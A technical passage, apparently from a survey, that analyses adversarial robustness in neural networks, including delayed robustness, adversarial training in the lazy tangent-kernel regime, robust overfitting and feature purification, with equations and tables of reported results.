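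Even the true Lipschitz constant is a worst-case measure. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that it equals the largest gradient length anywhere in the domain. When $k$ increases from 1 to 5, the Lipschitz constant of $\tanh(kx)$ also increases from 1 to 5, but the input $x=1$ stays the same distance from the decision boundary. Region migration creates steep slopes near the boundary, which would likewise raise the Lipschitz constant without necessarily bringing the boundary closer to the data.

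### Can late gains be squared with the theory?

In the earlier regression experiments, adversarial risk rose late in training, as theory predicts for noisy labels. Those experiments differ from the ones on delayed robustness in more than the length of training:

| Experiment | Task and labels | Limit on the perturbation | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, one-dimensional data | Regression, added noise of standard deviation 0.3 | Up to 0.05 | Risk rises |
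| Peng and Yang, fuel consumption | Regression, real measurements | 0.1 per input | Error rises |
| Humayun and colleagues, MNIST | Ten classes, mostly correct labels | 0.03 to 0.20 per pixel | Accuracy under attack rises |
| Fahradyan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ten classes, mostly correct labels | 0.0025 per pixel | Accuracy under attack rises |

Label noise is the most plausible reason for the difference. The logarithmic growth in risk doesn't apply to images, because they lie too far apart. The experiment with random labels on MNIST showed that memorization delays region migration, but it can't show whether label noise explains the difference, because with entirely random labels there is no correct function for measuring errors on new images. A better test would corrupt only some of the labels and measure robustness on clean test images over a long run.

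Delayed robustness means that the final network is more robust than it was earlier in training. This is compatible with the margin theorems, which show that the final network can be much less robust than the best possible one. With ten orthogonal clusters, even the averaged network has a flip distance at a cluster center of 32 percent of the input's length. A limit of 0.1 per pixel on MNIST allows a change of at most 31 percent, so a network as fragile as the theory predicts could still pass most of the tests. These image networks were also trained on ten class labels, which discourage averaging.

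Margin theory suggests why robustness might improve late in training, even without weight decay. In the earlier linear example with 10,000 dimensions and 1,000 training inputs, leftover initial weights hold the flip distance at the training inputs to 1.0 when the outputs are 1. If a classification loss keeps raising the outputs, the learned weights grow in proportion while the leftover weights stay the same. The flip distance rises to 2.6 when the outputs reach 5, and approaches 3.0 as they grow further. Because the outputs grow only logarithmically, much of this gain comes long after the model has classified every example correctly.

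With squared loss, the outputs stop at their targets, but weight decay can produce a similar delay. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that linear regression with weight decay can fit the training data early but predict new examples poorly for a long time before predicting them well. Their result concerns ordinary error, but the leftover weights in the linear example also make the model sensitive. The model fits the labels within a training time of about 1. With a decay rate of 0.001, the leftover weights take until about 2,300 to shrink to a tenth of their initial size, and the flip distance rises from 1.0 to 2.9.

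Weight decay is ruled out as a general explanation for delayed robustness, because Humayun and colleagues found the delay even though they used no weight decay outside their MNIST experiments. Its effect on timing is unclear. Their summary table says stronger weight decay delays robustness on MNIST, while their main text says it can delay or hasten robustness in a CIFAR-10 network, depending on the amount. Patel and Montúfar found that stronger weight decay typically lowers local complexity. These results are compatible if weight decay delays migration but makes it go further.

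In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) studied networks that learn modular addition. They found that the weight norm did not track when generalization began, whereas new measures based on robustness and information theory correlated well with it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives delayed generalization without weight decay in a solvable model. The model can learn the useful feature early, while leftover contributions from irrelevant directions delay or prevent high test accuracy.

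Leftover initial weights and region migration could both contribute to delayed robustness. To separate their effects, one could train the same network from mirrored weights, which make its initial output zero, and use gradient-free attacks to check whether robustness still improves late in training.

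## What does adversarial training change in each regime?

The loss in ordinary training contains no perturbed inputs, so any robustness it produces is a side effect. Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs to the loss and looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|v_i\|\le r}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+v_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss within radius $r$ of a training input. Computing it exactly is infeasible for most networks, so each training step approximates it with an attack such as PGD, which perturbs the training inputs to raise the current network's loss. A gradient step then lowers the loss on those perturbed inputs while holding them fixed.

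For a linear classifier $f(x)=w^\top x$, the worst perturbation is known exactly. It moves the input by $r$ along $w$, against the label $y$, and the step with learning rate $\alpha$ becomes

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha s\Big(y\,x-r\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big),$$

where $s$ is the slope of the loss. The term $y\,x$ is the ordinary update. The other term shortens $w$ in every direction, including those orthogonal to all the training data. In the earlier linear example, removing the leftover initial weights in those directions triples the flip distance at the training inputs. A linear model has a fixed tangent kernel, so adversarial training can help even when no features change.

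### Can adversarial training make a lazy network robust?

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that adversarial training of a wide network reaches a robust training loss close to the best available near the network's initial weights. The guarantee covers only the attack used in training, so training against a weak attack does not guarantee robustness to stronger ones.

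The proof is difficult because a tiny change in the weights can completely change the perturbation that the attack finds. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the attacker as an opponent who picks a new loss function at every step. Let $W_*$ be the most robust weights in the region. The loss of $W_*$ on any perturbed inputs the attacker picks is at most its worst-case loss. Near initialization the network is almost linear in its weights, so whenever the current weights do clearly worse than $W_*$ on those inputs, a small gradient step brings them closer to $W_*$. This can't continue indefinitely, so at some step their loss must be nearly as low as that of $W_*$.

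For two-layer networks with a smooth activation, the width must be at least of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is the radius of the region and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap in loss. With $R=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the constant set to 1, the network needs a million hidden units. The theorem for deep ReLU networks also requires projecting the weights back into the region after each step. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) later analyzed convergence for ReLU networks without this projection.

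None of this helps if every network in the region is fragile. Gao and colleagues assume that the tangent kernel's function space contains a function that fits all permitted perturbations of the training examples, and they show that a wide enough network can then approximate it near initialization. Wang and colleagues replied that this assumption may be false, since by their theorem a single gradient step fools every network close enough to its random start. The two results make different assumptions, although both use inputs of length 1:

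| | Gao and colleagues, two layers | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Smooth, with bounded slope | ReLU |
| Initial function | Zero, from paired units | Random |
| Permitted movement | Total distance $R$, which depends on the data, the radius and $\varepsilon$ | $C_0/\sqrt m$ per unit, with $C_0$ fixed |
| Width | At least of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$ | From about $d^{2.4}$ to $\exp(d^{0.24})$ |
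| Input dimension | Any, but $R$ can grow exponentially with it | Large |
| Perturbation radius | Any, if regions with different labels don't overlap | Of order $1/\sqrt d$ |

Wang and colleagues list the paired output weights among the "potentially unimportant" differences. But the pairing removes the initial gradient that their proof relies on, and without it a lazy network can be robust. Suppose the two classes lie at $u$ and $-u$ for a unit vector $u$. Each pair of hidden units starts with the same weights $w$ and output weights $+1$ and $-1$. Move the positive unit by $2u/\sqrt m$ and the negative unit by $-2u/\sqrt m$. The pair then contributes

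$$\frac1{\sqrt m}\left[\sigma\Big(w^\top x+\frac{2u^\top x}{\sqrt m}\Big)-\sigma\Big(w^\top x-\frac{2u^\top x}{\sqrt m}\Big)\right].$$

For any increasing activation, this has the same sign as $u^\top x$. The whole network therefore predicts the same classes as the linear classifier $u^\top x$, and flipping its prediction at $u$ requires a perturbation with the same length as the input. With the ReLU, the output at $u$ is about 1. Each unit has moved at most $2/\sqrt m$, which is within the limit set by Wang and colleagues' definition of lazy training. The construction works in any dimension.

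The convergence theorem therefore still holds, but the robust loss it guarantees depends on the starting function and the data. For an ordinary random start in high dimensions, even training that gets close to the best robust loss nearby leaves the loss high. For a paired start, the best nearby loss can be low if the classes are easy to separate. On harder data, $R$ may have to grow exponentially with $d$, and the required width then exceeds the upper limit in Wang and colleagues' theorem.

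Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to any input chosen before the random weights, including training inputs. Their further objection, that Gao and colleagues bound only the loss on training examples, therefore doesn't show that the two results concern different inputs.

Gao and colleagues also proved that robust fitting requires a larger model, as measured by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A class that can fit any labels on $n$ well-separated points, and keep each label constant within a fixed radius, has a VC dimension of at least order $nd$. Ordinary fitting needs only about $n\log n$. For 1,000 examples in 784 dimensions, ignoring constants, $nd$ is 784,000 and $n\log n$ is about 7,000. The product $nd$ also appears in Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, but Gao and colleagues' result doesn't require label noise.

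### Why might long adversarial training lose what it gained?

In practice, a network's robustness on new data often rises early in adversarial training and then falls. Rice and colleagues (2020) called this robust overfitting. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) tried to explain it with a closed-form solution for lazy networks.

They replaced the fixed radius with an attack that climbs the loss by gradient flow for a time $S$, at a rate $\eta_i$ for example $i$. With squared loss and a linearized network, this attack multiplies the error at example $i$ by $e^{g_i^2\eta_iS}$, where $g_i$ is the length of the initial function's gradient there. The solution for a single output is

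$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\big)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where $\Xi(t)$ is a diagonal matrix with entries

$$\Xi_i(t)=\int_0^t e^{g_i^2\eta_i(\tau)S}\,d\tau.$$

Under ordinary training, every $\Xi_i$ is $t$ when the loss is half the summed squared error. Adversarial training therefore acts as if time ran faster for some examples than for others. For an example with $g_i=0.7$ and $\eta_iS=1$, time runs 1.63 times as fast. As training continues, the exponential term vanishes however fast each example's time runs, so the network ends at the same function as under ordinary training. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and believe it is the main cause of robust overfitting.

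*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* contrasts this result with that of Gao and colleagues. The two results are compatible on this point because Gao and colleagues bound the lowest loss reached during training, and the loss can be higher at later steps.

However, the degeneration comes largely from how Fu and Wang model the attack. Their attack moves an input at a speed proportional to the current error, so it doesn't move an example that the network already fits exactly. An attack with a fixed radius would still move that example and could change its predicted class. The linearized update also evaluates the kernel at the original inputs instead of the perturbed ones. In the linear model, this drops the term that shortens the leftover weights.

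Fu and Wang justify the linearization with a theorem in which the input dimension and the widths go to infinity while the training time stays fixed. The conclusion about endless training therefore applies to the linearized formula, and the theorem doesn't establish how a finite network behaves over such times. Under the formula, adversarial training can also do little to help. In the infinite-width limit, if all inputs have the same length and all the rates $\eta_i$ are equal, every $\Xi_i$ is the same. Adversarial training then passes through the same functions as ordinary training but reaches them sooner.

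Fu and Wang also used the formula to build a training method, Adv-NTK. It treats the entries of $\Xi$ as adjustable training times, one for each training image and class, and chooses them to minimize the loss on 2,000 held-out images under attack. They tested it on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, allowing changes of up to 4/255, or about 0.016, per pixel. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack:

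| Network | Finite width, adversarial training | Infinite width, ordinary training to the end | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 30.6 | 9.9 | 27.4 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0 | 24.4 | 30.9 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 18.3 | 5.0 | 29.3 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0 | 16.0 | 26.6 |

Adversarial training of the deepest finite networks failed completely, since 10 percent accuracy is what guessing achieves with ten classes. Adjusting the training times gives substantial gains, but the comparison omits ordinary early stopping, the special case in which all the times are equal. Early stopping alone can make a lazy network more robust, so some or all of the gain might not come from adversarial training. Finite networks usually showed robust overfitting, and their best checkpoints were more robust than Adv-NTK. Fu and Wang suspect that the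 nonlinearity of finite networks adds robustness that their theory doesn't account for.

Another explanation is that the network fits noise. Fu and Wang cite Li and Li (2023) as showing that adversarial training gradually makes a two-layer convolutional network memorize the random noise in individual perturbed examples, which doesn't help it resist attacks on new examples. The harm resembles that of interpolation under ordinary training, and it doesn't require the network to be in the lazy regime.

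With random features, adversarial training can change only how the network combines its fixed hidden units. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) analyses this case, and Fu and Wang summarize its result as double descent in model size, meaning that the error on attacked inputs rises to a peak and then falls as the model grows. Dohmatob found a similar peak in the sensitivity of random features without adversarial training.

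### How does adversarial training change learned features?

In a network that learns features, adversarial training can also change what the hidden units respond to. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that the necessary change is small. They argue that ordinary training finds useful features but adds a little of every other feature to each hidden unit, and that adversarial training removes these additions, which they call dense mixtures.

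In the sparse-coding model, each input is a combination of about $k$ out of $d$ orthogonal features, plus noise, with $k$ well below $\sqrt d$. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features' coefficients, so every feature correlates slightly with the label. Each gradient step moves a unit's weights towards inputs that correlate with the label, so every unit accumulates a small amount of every feature.

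A simplified example shows why this hardly matters until someone attacks. Each input contains 900 of a million possible features, with coefficients of $1/30$ or $-1/30$, so the input has length 1. The label is the sign of the sum of the coefficients, and this sum is typically about 1 in size. A linear classifier can add up all million coefficients, but then it also responds to the 999,100 features that are absent, and an attacker can change each of them slightly.

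A robust network has two hidden units per feature, which respond only when its coefficient is above $1/60$ or below $-1/60$. Now add 0.0002 times every feature to each unit's weight vector. The new vector still has a cosine of 0.98 with the pure feature, and on unperturbed inputs without noise the two networks predict the same classes. Their flip distances are very different:

| Classifier | Typical output | Gradient length | Flip distance |
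|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Units with dense mixtures | 0.68 | 183 | 0.004 |
| Pure units | 0.5 | 30 | 0.017 |

The mixtures respond weakly to an unperturbed input because such an input contains few features and their signs mostly cancel. A perturbation can push all million features in the same direction, making the 900 active units respond together. An attack on this network points almost entirely along the dense mixture, so training on the attacked inputs subtracts that direction from the weights, as it shortened $w$ in the linear model.

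Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training on such data gives a two-layer ReLU network almost perfect accuracy on new inputs but almost zero accuracy under attack, even with unlimited data and weight decay. Adversarial training with a simple gradient attack then makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size, including those the attack would not have found. The mixtures depend on the data and gradient descent, and very little on the random initial weights, so a perturbation that causes errors in one network also causes errors in others trained separately.

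They also proved that no linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or tangent-kernel model for this network achieves meaningful robust accuracy on the same data, whatever algorithm trains it. These models can't filter out weak signals as units with a threshold can. This result limits lazy training more seriously than Wang and colleagues' theorem does, because removing the initial function doesn't avoid it. But it depends on the data, and a tangent-kernel model can be robust on an easier task, as in the two-class example above.

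To test the idea on images, Allen-Zhu and Li compared the hidden weights of AlexNet and ResNet-34 before training, after ordinary training and after further adversarial training. For most units, they expected a cosine below about 0.2 between the initial and trained weights, and above about 0.8 between the weights after ordinary and adversarial training, and they report that both networks fit this pattern. After ordinary training, ResNet-34 had an accuracy of over 80 percent, but 0 percent under attack. After adversarial training, its accuracy was over 65 percent, and over 42 percent under attack. Small changes in the weights can therefore greatly increase robustness. However, adversarial training started from the ordinarily trained weights, which makes a high cosine more likely, and the cosine doesn't show that the part of the weights removed by adversarial training was a dense mixture.

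### Does robust training leave the lazy regime?

*Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) tested this directly by tracking the tangent kernel of a ResNet18 over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel changed rapidly at first and came close to its final form within 30 epochs, but the two final kernels were different. When Loo and colleagues switched from ordinary to adversarial training after 50 epochs, the kernel changed again, but much less than at the start. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that adversarial training mostly adjusts existing features.

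*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) reports that the kernel can change as adversarial training continues, and criticizes earlier work for looking only at the early stage.

To find out how much robustness comes from the kernel, Loo and colleagues froze it at different points and trained a linearized network on top. They subtracted the earlier network's output, so the new network started from the zero function and inherited only the kernel. The table gives percentage accuracy on unperturbed and attacked CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 4/255 per pixel:

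| Frozen kernel | Then ordinary training: unperturbed, attacked | Then adversarial training: unperturbed, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| From initialization | 34.1, 0.0 | 10.5, 6.3 |
| After ordinary training | 85.1, 41.4 | 84.9, 76.2 |
| After adversarial training | 79.7, 55.5 | 81.2, 57.5 |

Adversarial training of the whole network, without freezing anything, gave 81.6 and 51.8 percent.

With the initial kernel, adversarial training reached 6.3 percent robust accuracy, which is no better than guessing. In this experiment, a network had to leave its initial lazy regime to become robust, though it could then train linearly around the new kernel. The 6.3 percent probably understates what an initial kernel can do. Fu and Wang's infinite-width convolutional networks kept their initial kernels and reached up to 31 percent under the same perturbation limit, although they used a different architecture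 and tuned the training times. Even 31 percent is well below the 51.8 percent of a network that learns features.

The 76.2 percent is harder to believe. It means that a kernel learned without adversarial examples supports a much more robust classifier than a kernel learned with them. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation, and warn that nobody has shown their gradient-based attack to be reliable against linearized networks. In another experiment that adds to the doubt, they took the kernel after 10 epochs of adversarial training and continued with ordinary training. Accuracy under attack was 62.1 percent with the kernel frozen but only 45.0 percent when the weights trained normally at a very low learning rate, even though this moved the kernel by a cosine distance of just 0.014. Either robustness is extremely sensitive to small changes in the kernel, or the attack works less well on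 linearized networks. Attacks that don't use gradients could distinguish these explanations.

Loo and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples generated for kernel classifiers fool fully trained networks. Examples from the initial kernel did not transfer at all, but examples from kernels taken a few epochs into ordinary training transferred well. The perturbations that fool a trained image network therefore seem to depend mainly on features it learns early in training. Theories based on the initial kernel do not include these features.
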